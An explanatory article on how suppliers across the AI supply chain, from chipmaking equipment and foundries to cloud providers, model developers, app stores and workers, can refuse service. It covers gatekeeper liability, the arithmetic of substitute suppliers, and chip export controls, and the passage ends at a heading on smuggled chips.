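# Refusing service in the AI supply chain: who could do it, and how well it works

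## Who does AI development depend on?

Companies build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems with goods and services they mostly buy from one another: specialised chips, data centre space, trained models, payment processing, and the work of engineers and data labellers. Every seller in this supply chain can refuse to sell. Some writers and campaigners see that power as a way to hold AI developers and their customers to rules that no government enforces. Others object that it turns private companies into police. Refusal of service means declining, suspending or ending supply, or supplying only if the customer keeps to a rule. How much a refusal hurts depends largely on how easily the customer can replace the supplier. A chipmaker that is refused one particular kind of machine has no other supplier, while a small business that loses its web host can usually find another within days.

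### One chatbot, from chip to user

Suppose a small firm sells a phone app in which people practise Spanish with a chatbot. The firm designed the lessons and screens but did not make the model, the trained program that writes the chatbot's replies. Few organisations could make one. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) attributes this to the large quantities of relevant data, the scarce expertise, and the storage, networking and computing that advanced models need.

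When a learner types a sentence, the app sends it over the internet to the company that developed the model. That company runs the model on chips in a data centre, returns a reply and bills the firm behind the app for the request. This arrangement is called API (application programming interface) access. The provider keeps the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The file that holds them makes up the trained model, and anyone who has it can run the model on suitable hardware.

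The firm could instead use an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. It could get the weights from a hosting site, rent chips from a cloud provider and run the chatbot itself. The developer could then no longer switch the chatbot off, because nothing would pass through the developer's machines. The firm would still need the rented chips every day, though it would need the hosting site only once.

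Any supplier or service that an AI developer or user needs and does not control is a point of dependence. A chokepoint is a point of dependence with so few substitutes that one refusal, or a few, can stop the customer or seriously delay it. The model developer is clearly a point of dependence for the Spanish app. Whether it is also a chokepoint depends on how easily the firm can move to another developer's model. Cobbe and her colleagues point out that plugging into a ready-made API is far easier than building the technology behind it, which makes one API fairly replaceable by another. But *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a study of the parties to AI supply chains, adds that an application built around one model's quirks can be costly to "transplant" to another. The firm would have to rewrite its instructions to the model and test every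 lesson again. A firm with several comparable models on offer can do this work and keep operating.

Most of the companies between the chip and the learner are intermediaries, which connect a developer to its users or resources. They include cloud providers, hosting sites, app stores and payment firms. An intermediary may be able to end a customer's AI work even if it takes no part in that work.

### Chips and the machines that make them

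The bottom of the chain is compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Manufacturers print the finest circuits on these chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts ASML's share of the whole lithography business, which covers all printing of circuits with light, at about 83%. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines still print most layers on every advanced chip. *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* names Nikon and Canon of Japan and SMEE of China as ASML's rivals in DUV, though only at the lower end.

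A refusal by ASML would take effect slowly. The company shipped 48 EUV systems in 2025 and ended the year with €38.8 billion in unfilled orders, more than its €32.7 billion in revenue for the year, so customers already wait in a queue longer than a year's output. A chipmaker that lost its place in the queue would lose production it had planned for later. Its existing machines would keep running as long as it could get spare parts and maintenance, which it also buys largely from ASML.

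The next layer up is fabrication. Many companies that design AI chips own no factories and pay contract manufacturers, called foundries, to make their chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. (TSMC) had a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that Samsung had 5.9%, the Chinese firm SMIC had 5.4%, and United Microelectronics and GlobalFoundries had less than 4% each.

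These shares cover all contract chipmaking, including cheap chips for televisions and power supplies, so they probably understate TSMC's hold on AI chips. United Microelectronics and GlobalFoundries stopped competing to make the smallest circuits years ago, and export controls keep SMIC from getting EUV machines. Samsung and Intel remain as alternatives for the most advanced work, but a designer that moved to either would have to adapt its chip to a different manufacturing process, which commonly takes a year or more. It also couldn't expect to get its chips made at TSMC through another customer's order, since TSMC's most advanced lines were running at full capacity in the same quarter.

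Nvidia leads chip design by a smaller margin. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounted for 62.5% of the AI computing power that designers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google for 25.4% (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*, 2026). Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and counts chips when they are delivered and ready to install, which may be some time before a data centre switches them on.

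Google's quarter of the market gives outside buyers less of an alternative than its size suggests, because Google builds its tensor processing units (TPUs) largely for its own data centres. Epoch AI estimates that these chips gave Google more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025. Customers can rent TPUs through Google's cloud business, and Google has begun to sell them to other data-centre operators.

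Buyers are nevertheless moving away from Nvidia. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* reports an analysis by Michael Cembalest of the bank JPMorgan, who finds that Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers has dropped to 39%, from more than 80% in 2023–2025. This is compatible with Epoch AI's 62.5%, which counts chips already delivered rather than contracts for future computing. Cembalest also cites an AI developer that now gets models running on AMD's chips in three days, down from six to twelve months, because newer AI models do the engineering. This is only one developer's report, and customers would still have to obtain the AMD chips.

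Developers have a growing choice of chip designers, but this does little to reduce their dependence on TSMC. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips and also supplies Nvidia's rivals, so a developer that switches designers may well still depend on the same manufacturer.

### Cloud providers and the layers near the user

Most AI developers rent at least part of their compute. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 26% of the cloud infrastructure market, Microsoft's Azure 19% and Google Cloud 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Together they had 61% of a market worth $167.7 billion that quarter. AI-specific services made up about a third of that market, and the rest included ordinary storage, databases and web hosting.

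Many smaller cloud providers compete behind the three leaders. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) puts Oracle and Alibaba at 4% each, Elon Musk's SpaceX/xAI at 3%, and CoreWeave at 2%. CoreWeave is one of the "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out mainly AI chips and are taking market share from the established providers.

Losing a cloud provider stops a product almost at once. When AWS failed by accident on 13 June 2023, the outage disrupted the Associated Press, McDonald's and Reddit (van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari, 2024, *Big AI*). A deliberate cut-off would affect customers in the same way, but it would not end after a few hours. How long a customer stays offline depends on its size. The Spanish app could reopen on another cloud within days if it had kept copies of its files. A developer in the middle of training a large model would need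 many thousands of available chips in one place, and few providers have that many to spare when demand is heavy.

The comparison below lists suppliers in order from the factory to the user, with data owners and employees at the end. The times are rough orders of magnitude based on what each supplier delivers, and contracts or stockpiles can lengthen them.

| Layer | What it supplies | Largest suppliers | What a refusal switches off | How soon | Substitutes |
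|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | Machines that print and etch chips | ASML, with all of EUV, per Tom's Hardware | New production lines | Years; sooner if maintenance stops | None for EUV; Nikon, Canon and SMEE for some DUV |
| Chip fabrication | Finished chips to a customer's design | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, per The Tribune | New chips | Months | Samsung or Intel, after a redesign |
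| Chip design | AI chips and the software to use them | Nvidia 62.5%, Google 25.4%, per Hindustan Times | Expansion; installed chips keep working | Months | AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei |
| Cloud and data centres | Rented compute and storage | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, per TelecomTV | Live products and training runs | Minutes to days | Oracle, neoclouds; scarce for very large orders |
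| Model developers | API access, or weights | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Every feature that calls the API | Minutes | Rival APIs, open-weight models |
| Model-hosting sites | Downloads of weights and datasets | Hugging Face | New downloads; existing copies keep working | At once, for newcomers | Other sites, direct copying |
| App stores | Installation and updates on phones | Apple, Google | New installations and updates | At once, for newcomers | A website; on Android, direct installation |
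| Payment firms | Card and online payments | Visa, Mastercard; processors such as Stripe and PayPal | Income | The next charge | Other processors, bank transfer, cryptocurrency |
| Web hosts and security services | A reachable site, and protection from attack | Amazon, Cloudflare, Akamai | The website | Minutes to days | Many hosts; fewer firms that can absorb large attacks |
| Data owners | Text, images and records for training | Publishers, social media companies | Access to new material | The next training run | Other data, older copies, machine-generated text |
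| Employees | Research, engineering, operations | Staff of developers and suppliers | The projects they work on | Days to months | New hires, contractors |

Refusals by suppliers with few competitors tend to take longer to have an effect. The suppliers of machines and chips have few competitors, but their customers can keep using what they already have for months or years. Suppliers near the user can cut off service within minutes, but most of them have many competitors.

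App stores and card networks are the exceptions. Apple and Google control the normal way of installing apps on nearly every phone outside China, and in most countries iPhone owners have no other official source. A business can easily replace its payment processor, but the new one usually runs charges over the same Visa and Mastercard networks and has to follow the same rules. Switching therefore doesn't help if either network's rules exclude that kind of business. The Spanish app could fall back on a website if a store removed it, or on bank transfers if the card networks refused it, but it would lose many customers either way.

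Model-hosting sites are in a weaker position. They moderate what people upload, but removing a file doesn't disable copies that have already been downloaded. Data owners have a similar limitation. A newspaper that blocks AI developers from its archive affects future models, but not models already trained on it.

AI development depends on data workers as well as researchers. Cobbe and her co-authors describe how AI companies outsource the cleaning and labelling of data to low-paid workers in insecure jobs in the Global South, through firms such as Sama or Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. Individual data workers are easy to replace, while senior researchers are not, because expertise in training advanced models is scarce. Both groups gain leverage from collective refusal, in which several people or organisations jointly withhold cooperation for a shared reason.

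### Dependence in both directions

Researchers who study accountability in algorithmic supply chains ask who should answer for a system that many companies produced together. Cobbe and her co-authors, who work in law and computer science, found that a provider with a great many customers depends only a little on each, while a customer may rely on the provider for the core of its business. They argue that whichever party needs the other less has more power. They also found the chains consolidating around Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose services appear even in applications that use none of their AI. In 2023 these providers did little or no checking of who their customers were or what they intended to do, so they could refuse service but knew little about which customers they might want to refuse.

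Van der Vlist and colleagues studied the three big cloud platforms, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, using a method from research on platform governance, which examines how companies set the terms for everyone who builds on their services. They wrote software to collect the platforms' product pages, sorted 852 offerings into categories and traced which products referred to which others. They found that each company had built every part of AI production into its cloud business, from infrastructure through models to applications, and also ran a marketplace for other firms' products. They call this merging of AI with the largest technology companies "Big AI". They also found that 49.2% of Google's product pages mentioned AI or machine learning, compared with 36.8% of Microsoft's and 9% of Amazon's. These percentages reflect how the companies describe their products and don't measure how hard it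 is for a customer to leave. The breadth of the offering matters more directly for refusal, because a customer that falls out with one of the three could lose its chips, its model and its sales channel in a single decision.

Unequal dependence describes the Spanish app well but OpenAI and Anthropic much less well, because the cloud companies have invested in these developers, earn revenue from them and sell their models.

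Microsoft and OpenAI were the closest pair. Van der Vlist and her co-authors report that, around 2023, Microsoft had committed about $11 billion to OpenAI over several years. Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Microsoft held an exclusive licence to build OpenAI's models into its own products, including Microsoft 365, Bing and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Microsoft could have crippled OpenAI by withdrawing its data centres, but that would have damaged its own investment and the supply of new models for its software. Azure's exclusivity later ended, and OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft as it signed large computing contracts with Oracle and CoreWeave and then, in November 2025, announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS.

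Anthropic spread its dependence earlier. It named Google a preferred cloud provider and trained models on Google's TPUs, while Amazon offered Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, its service for renting models. Amazon announced in September 2023 that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google has also invested. Both companies therefore host Anthropic's models, own part of the company and compete with it, Amazon through its Titan models and Google through Gemini. Having two hosts gives Anthropic bargaining power that a customer of a single cloud lacks. Moving a large model between them still takes engineering work, because TPUs and Amazon's own chips need different software.

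Money also flows from the developers to their cloud providers. Cyprus Mail's *Cloud market grows 25 per cent as enterprises move beyond AI pilots* (2025) linked AWS's faster growth in the third quarter of 2025 partly to demand from its Anthropic partnership, and the 40% rise in Azure's revenue partly to Microsoft's renewed agreement with OpenAI. A year later, growth had risen to 39% for AWS, 48% for Azure and 103% for Google Cloud. None of these reports shows how much revenue the two developers bring in, so it is uncertain how heavily the cloud companies depend on them. But a provider that expelled either developer would lose one of the customers behind its growth, probably to a direct competitor.

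The two developers have also become cloud sellers. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic held about 2% of the market and OpenAI about 1%. Synergy counts the part of their business that other companies build on, largely API access. A firm like the one behind the Spanish app can now buy Claude from Anthropic directly or through Amazon's Bedrock, so Amazon competes for that sale with Anthropic, which also pays Amazon for computing power.

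Similar ties exist further down the chain. TSMC is ASML's largest customer and planned to raise its capital spending by 37% in 2026, to $56 billion. Analysts estimate that chipmakers spend about a quarter of such budgets on lithography, mostly with ASML. ASML could therefore hardly refuse TSMC without severely reducing its own sales. Nvidia finances some of the companies that buy its chips, so it could hurt them by withholding capital as well as chips. By Cembalest's figures, it spent 58% of its operating cash flow over three quarters on equity investments and acquisitions. He says a change in Nvidia's financing could affect the AI infrastructure companies CoreWeave, Nebius, Applied Digital and IREN.

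## When does a supplier's refusal stop anyone?

A supplier's refusal may not stop a customer, because the customer can buy from someone else. Lawyers worked on this problem long before AI, in cases where one person's help makes another person's misconduct possible. A company that wants to publish false accounts needs an accountant to sign them. If the state can't catch the company in time, it can punish accountants who sign, and then honest or frightened accountants will refuse. This prevents the fraud only if the company can't find another accountant who will sign.

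### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, called this strategy gatekeeper liability: the law penalises private parties who could disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation and who fail to do so. Gatekeeper enforcement is a slightly wider term for making an intermediary prevent its customers' misconduct by withholding its service, whether the pressure comes from liability or from something else. Kraakman set four conditions for compelling it, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes and applies to internet companies. In paraphrase:

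1. The misconduct is serious, and no penalty that the state can practicably impose on the wrongdoer deters it.
2. Private parties have too little reason of their own to act as gatekeepers.
3. The gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever other suppliers they could turn to.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

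Kraakman had lawyers and accountants in mind. A cloud provider that rents out chips and a site that hosts model weights differ from those professions and from each other, so they meet different conditions.

A state could fine most large customers of a cloud provider directly, because a developer that rents thousands of chips has offices, assets and a contract in its own name. But the state has to know about a violation first. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that governments often rely on what AI companies report about themselves, and that the companies have growing incentives to obscure it. Developers abroad may also be out of a state's reach. The case for using cloud providers as gatekeepers therefore rests on hidden violations and foreign customers. At a hosting site, the wrongdoers are much harder to find. Someone can upload a file under a pseudonym,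 and the person who misuses it may be one of thousands who downloaded it without giving a name. Zittrain describes the same difficulty with early online defamation, where the people responsible were hard to find and probably too poor to pay damages.

Cloud providers have weak reasons to police their customers unprompted, because they earn money for every hour a customer's chips run. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, observes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. But a cloud provider that hosts a developer's models, and perhaps owns part of the developer, benefits if the developer grows by breaking a rule. Kraakman treats this lack of incentive as an argument for legal compulsion, and it also makes voluntary refusal less likely. A hosting site has less at stake in each file, since most downloads are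 free. It loses little by removing a file and has a reputation to protect, so a state has less need to compel it.

The reliability condition is the hardest to meet. A cloud provider could probably satisfy it for a developer training a large model, but not for a small firm that needs ten chips. Heim and colleagues add that some leading AI companies run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the firms that do, so the provider that would have to refuse may be part of the same company as the developer. They therefore want the rules to cover internal supply.

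A hosting site's refusal also stops being effective once other people hold copies of the model. Zittrain describes a parallel in Grokster, a file-sharing company that lost a copyright case in the US Supreme Court in 2005. He writes that the decision had no practical effect on how people distributed and used that kind of software. Newer file-sharing programs no longer relied on central websites and services that a court could shut down. He expected regulators to turn next to software developers and ask for programs that the developers could recall or modify after users had obtained them. The equivalent for AI would be a model that needs its developer's permission each time it runs. Ordinary open-weight files contain no such check.

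Cloud providers do best at detection. They already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably develop ways to tell training a model from running it, and to estimate how much compute a job has used. Providers cannot see what data a customer trains on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to its code and data. So a provider could fairly easily enforce a rule about the size of a training run or the identity of the customer, but could hardly enforce one about what the model is for. A hosting site, by contrast, can open and test every file it hosts, but the harm happens on someone else's computer.

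Kraakman also counted costs to innocent third parties, who find it harder to deal with the gatekeeper. Zittrain cites the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani's argument that strict liability for online intermediaries would deter too much. An intermediary that is liable for every wrongdoer it lets through, but not for turning away innocent customers, will reject too many of them. These costs matter when a state chooses whether to punish the gatekeeper or the wrongdoer. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), an essay on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only where adding it deters wrongdoing more cost-effectively than the alternatives, and that this is hard to establish.

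### The arithmetic of substitutes

The chance that refusals stop a customer falls quickly as the number of possible suppliers grows. Suppose N suppliers could each serve the customer, and each independently refuses with probability r. The customer is stopped only if all N refuse, which happens with probability r^N (N copies of r multiplied together).

| Suppliers able to serve the customer | Each refuses half the time | Each refuses 90% of the time | Each refuses 99% of the time |
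|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 73% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% |
| 500 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.7% |

If three suppliers each refuse 90% of requests, a customer who asks all three has a 73% chance of being refused by all of them. With ten equally strict suppliers, that chance falls to 35%. The bottom row describes a model file that 500 people have copied. Even if each of them refuses 99% of requests to pass it on, someone who asks them all will almost certainly get it. For that person to have even a 50% chance of failing, each holder would have to refuse about 99.86% of requests. The number of holders also grows, because everyone who obtains the file becomes another possible supplier, whereas selling a chip doesn't create another chip.

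N counts only suppliers that could do the particular job, so in the same cloud market it may be three for a developer training a large model and hundreds for the firm with the Spanish app. When suppliers differ in strictness, the average r is a poor guide to whether a customer can find one. If nine suppliers always refuse and one never does, the average is 90%, but the customer always has a supplier.

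Everything above assumes that suppliers can replace one another, but sometimes a customer needs several at once. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, describes business transactions in which lawyers, investment bankers and accountants all take part and together guard against wrongdoing. Any one of them might block the deal. Suppose three such parties each refuse one time in five, independently of one another. If the customer needs all three and cannot replace any of them, it is stopped 49% of the time. If any one of the three would do, it is stopped only when all three refuse, which happens less than 1% of the time. An AI developer is in a mixture of these situations, because it needs chips, hosting and a way to get paid, but has several possible suppliers of each. A campaign to stop it would do better to look for the layer with the fewest substitutes than to add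 more refusers to a layer that has many.

The assumption that suppliers decide independently is also often wrong. They may obey the same law, consult the same blacklist, or depend on the same company further up the chain. If the ten suppliers who each refuse 90% of the time follow one common decision in half of all cases and decide separately in the other half, the customer fails to find a supplier 62% of the time, up from 35% when they always decide separately. If they always follow the common decision, the figure is 90%. The failure rate rises even though no supplier has become stricter, because a customer who is refused by one supplier is less likely to get a different answer from another. Heim and colleagues give airlines as a precedent for using companies as regulatory intermediaries, because regulations require them to check passengers' identities and deny boarding for specified violations.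 This works largely because a passenger who tries another airline meets the same rules. Shared rules also make mistakes worse, since a passenger whom the authorities have listed in error can't fly with any airline.

Besides co-ordinating suppliers, a law usually raises r, the probability of refusal, for the suppliers it covers, but not for the others. Suppose a law makes seven of the ten suppliers always refuse, and the remaining three are abroad and each independently refuse half the time. A customer who tries all ten then fails 12.5% of the time. If one of those three never refuses, the law stops no customer who is willing to approach that supplier. This is why Heim and colleagues say their scheme for cloud providers depends on many countries adopting it, since AI work could otherwise move to places with less oversight.

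### Watching a network and cutting someone off

Some states can impose a common rule on suppliers outside their borders. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, including firms with no presence in the United States. France's finance minister objected that the United States was not the world's economic policeman, but the penalties had force because so much of the world's finance passes through the American financial system.

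Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that large networks tend to develop hubs with far more connections than other members. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information about everyone whose money, messages or goods pass through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can see every cell. The state can also order the hub to cut off an adversary, which they call the chokepoint effect.

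To use a hub on its territory, a state also needs domestic institutions, meaning laws and agencies that can give the relevant order. Farrell and Newman compare financial messaging, through which banks notify one another of transfers, with internet communications. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies can both obtain information and exclude other countries, as long as they agree among themselves. On the internet, the United States has jurisdiction over some of the world's most important companies and can oblige them to hand over information without asking its allies, but it has no domestic institutions that would let it demand the exclusion of other states.

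The distinction is useful for AI because monitoring often works where cutting off service would not. A cloud provider that records its customers' compute use imposes little on them, so they have little reason to leave. If it expels a customer, it can no longer monitor that customer, who may move to a provider that keeps no records. A state that suspects a developer of breaking a rule may therefore prefer that the provider keep serving it. Heim and colleagues separate record keeping and verification from enforcement, and they tied record keeping to Executive Order 14110, under which the US government had begun to require cloud providers to identify foreign customers. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so this kind of monitoring also depends on continued government support.

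A company that sells API access is in the strongest position to refuse service, because every request reaches its machines and it can read, record or decline each one. A hosting site can count downloads, but once someone has a copy of a file, the site cannot see what they do with it or stop them from using it.

Farrell and Newman disagree with scholars who expect networks to spread power out. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, for instance, held that a global network has several possible hubs, and that imbalances tend to shrink as others fill the gaps. In the AI supply chain, the shift of buyers away from Nvidia fits Keohane and Nye's prediction, while TSMC's growing hold on chipmaking fits Farrell and Newman's. How long a chokepoint lasts seems to depend on how hard the supplier is to copy, and a state that relies on one should assess this separately for each layer.

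### Delay, cost, quality and bargaining

A refusal can affect a customer that eventually finds another supplier. The effects are separate, and one can occur without the others.

A refused customer loses time looking for another supplier. If the customer with ten possible suppliers approaches them one at a time, and each refuses 90% of the time, it will approach 6.5 of them on average before it succeeds or runs out. At an assumed week of negotiation each, that is more than six weeks. Advance notice shortens the interruption. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it intended to end the coding tool Cursor's access to its models, and proposed a date in November, which left weeks to arrange a replacement. Without notice, the customer's users lose service, although even then the interruption may be short. The harassment forum Kiwi Farms was back online within weeks after several infrastructure firms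 dropped it in 2022. The value of a delay to the refuser depends on what else happens in the meantime. If nothing else changes, the delay only postpones the activity, but six weeks may be enough for a court to rule or for a software company to fix the flaw that someone wanted to exploit.

Refusals can raise a customer's costs, because a supplier who knows that nine others have declined can charge more for as long as the arrangement lasts. The higher price discourages activities with thin profits but has little effect on those with rich backers. One drawback is that the extra money goes to the supplier with the fewest scruples.

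A customer may also have to accept a worse product, such as a weaker model or slower chips. The loss is the difference in quality between the refused product and the best one still available. For most uses, a slightly weaker model will do. But some tasks may be possible only with the most capable models, and a refusal by two or three leading developers could stop a customer from doing them, even though hundreds of other models remain available.

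A supplier can also use the power to refuse to change the terms of a deal without actually refusing service. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as an actor exploiting its position in a network to "gain a bargaining advantage over others in a contained system". Containment matters because a customer that can leave the system has less reason to give way. Successful threats also leave little public trace, since a customer that quietly changes its behaviour after a warning from its cloud provider doesn't make the news, while one that loses its account might. Documented refusals therefore probably overrepresent cases in which the threat had already failed.

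### When a customer accepts a condition

Most suppliers would rather keep a customer on new terms than lose it. The customer will accept a condition if obeying it costs less than leaving. Leaving has a one-time cost, for moving the work to another supplier, and often an ongoing one, because the next-best supplier is more expensive or worse.

The firm with the Spanish app can serve as an example again, this time with invented figures. Its model provider announces that customers may no longer use learners' conversations to target advertising. Obeying would cost the firm $3,000 a month in lost advertising income. Moving to another developer's model would cost $40,000, and then $1,500 a month in higher fees and lost income from learners who leave because the replies are worse.

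Over two years, obeying costs $72,000 and moving costs $76,000, so the firm accepts the condition. Over three years, obeying costs $108,000 and moving costs $94,000, so it moves. Moving breaks even after about 27 months, which is the $40,000 upfront cost divided by the $1,500 a month the firm then saves. If the condition had cost less than $1,500 a month, the firm would have accepted it however far ahead it planned.

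In this example, the one-off cost of moving is the main reason the app firm stays. AI tools may be lowering that cost, as one developer has reported for getting its models onto AMD's chips. If they cut the app firm's moving cost from $40,000 to $10,000, the firm would leave even with a two-year horizon, because leaving would cost $46,000 and staying $72,000. Customers who accept a supplier's conditions today may therefore leave in a few years.

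A firm is less likely to leave a provider if it expects rivals to impose the same rule. Suppose the firm is planning for three years and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the new provider will impose the same condition as soon as it has moved. That risk adds $27,000 to the expected cost of moving, a quarter of the $108,000 that obeying costs. The total rises from $94,000 to $121,000, which is more than the cost of obeying straight away, so the firm stays. A moderate chance that the rival would impose the condition is enough to keep the firm from moving, even if the rival has not refused anyone or announced a rule.

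### When refusing is worth it to the supplier

The firm's calculation assumes that it believes the threat. Whether it should depends on what the supplier stands to gain from carrying it out.

A supplier that refuses a sale loses all the profit on it, but stops the customer only if every other possible supplier also refuses. With three independent suppliers who each refuse 90% of the time, the other two both refuse in 81% of cases, so one supplier's refusal usually stops the customer. With ten such suppliers, the other nine all refuse in 39% of cases. If a copied file has 500 independent holders who each refuse 99% of the time, the other 499 all refuse in less than 1% of cases. A supplier in a crowded market therefore needs a reason to refuse that holds even if the customer goes elsewhere, such as avoiding legal liability, protecting its reputation, or not wanting to take part in the activity.

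*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when a person gains by refusing to deal with someone. In the model, people use AI agents to deal with one another in pairs. Each person picks either a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained AI, which can also cheat. Some people are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who prefer to cooperate if they expect the same in return. Everyone can see which AI the other person uses, but not whether that person is selfish. In the paper's example, two cooperators get 3 each and two cheats get 1 each. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

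If people have to deal with whomever they meet, selfish people use the unconstrained AI and exploit users of the moral one. Conditional cooperators earn less, so their share of the population shrinks until nobody uses the moral AI. Ao and Wu then let each person see the other's AI and refuse to interact. If either refuses, both get a fixed payoff, say 0.5, which has to be lower than what two cooperators get and higher than what a cheated cooperator gets.

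Refusal can now protect the cooperators completely. If everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't, everyone earns 3, selfish or not. A selfish person who switches to the unconstrained AI finds no one to cheat and earns 0.5. Nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium.

The same right to decline also allows much worse outcomes. Suppose that only 10% of people are conditional cooperators, who use the moral AI and refuse everyone else, while the other 90% carry on cheating one another. The refusers then get an average payoff of 0.75 and the people they refuse get 0.95, because the refused can still deal with most of the population. The refusers keep to their policy only because they value mutual cooperation for its own sake. If they made up more than a sixth of the population, this pattern would break down, because selfish people would do better by adopting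 the moral AI so that the refusers would deal with them. Even then the good outcome isn't guaranteed, because there is another equilibrium in which nobody refuses anyone and selfish people do better than conditional cooperators. Ao and Wu prove that selfish people never do worse than conditional cooperators in any equilibrium of the game, so refusal can at best make the two groups' payoffs equal.

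For suppliers, the model is useful for showing that the number of refusers matters. If only a few people in a large market refuse, they lose out while those they refuse trade among themselves, but a large enough group can make following its rule a condition of trade. The one-sixth threshold applies only to the model's invented payoffs, and the model leaves out much of what a real supplier faces. It pairs people at random, and a person whose partner declines gets no second match, whereas a refused customer can quickly try another supplier. Both sides of each pair are in the same position, whereas a cloud provider and its customer have different things to lose. The model also has no prices, so it can't show how large a contract a provider would give up to enforce a rule.

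## What can chip makers and cloud providers enforce?

Refusing to supply something works best when the customer can't copy it, hide it or make it themselves. Of everything AI developers buy, computing power comes closest to meeting these conditions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to four properties.

Large-scale computing is detectable, because training a big model often takes thousands of specialised chips in one data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold. It is quantifiable, because anyone can count chips and hours, while no agreed unit exists for good data or a clever algorithm. Very few firms make the chips, as the market shares of ASML, TSMC and Nvidia show. Sastry and colleagues argue that a government can therefore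 use compute to see who is developing advanced AI and to influence which systems developers build and when.

Each property has limits. Only large sites are easy to detect, and a firm that needs ten chips can keep them in two ordinary servers. A chip maker mostly loses its power to exclude users once it has sold the chips. The amount of compute measures the effort put into training a model, not how dangerous the model is. Heim and colleagues want regulators to keep revising any compute threshold, because better algorithms let developers train a powerful model with less compute.

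A chip maker decides once whether to refuse a customer, before it ships the chips, while a cloud provider keeps the chips and can cut off individual customers at any time. For this reason, Heim and colleagues call cloud oversight more precise than a ban on exporting hardware. Governments have nevertheless relied far more on chip makers.

### Four years of chip export controls

An export control forbids companies to ship certain goods abroad without a government licence, so sellers must refuse orders the government hasn't approved. The United States imposed broad controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022. It tightened them a year later to cover Chinese-headquartered companies overseas and chips that Nvidia and others had designed to fall just under the performance limits, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

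The controls depend on refusals by Nvidia and by two non-American companies, ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, reports that the Netherlands and Japan have joined the United States in restricting sales of chipmaking machines. The US government claims authority over many chips made in Taiwan because their makers use American tools and software. In 2024 TSMC itself stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo matched one inside a Huawei AI processor.

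Foundries see a design and an order, and neither reliably reveals the final user. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which sets out checks for foundries and for the firms that package and test chips. Foundries must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted unless the foundry can show otherwise.

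A Chinese developer therefore faces refusals at several points in the supply chain. It can't buy Nvidia's best chips, a Chinese designer can't simply have equivalents made at TSMC, and a Chinese foundry can't get the EUV machines it would need to catch up. China has been slow to produce replacements. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

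Chinese developers have got round the controls by using less powerful legal chips, smuggled chips and rented chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the American limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US government began to require licences for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The same report cites a Financial Times finding that smugglers brought over $1 billion of AI chips into China between that April and July, while the H20 ban was in force.

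### Smuggled chips and rented chips

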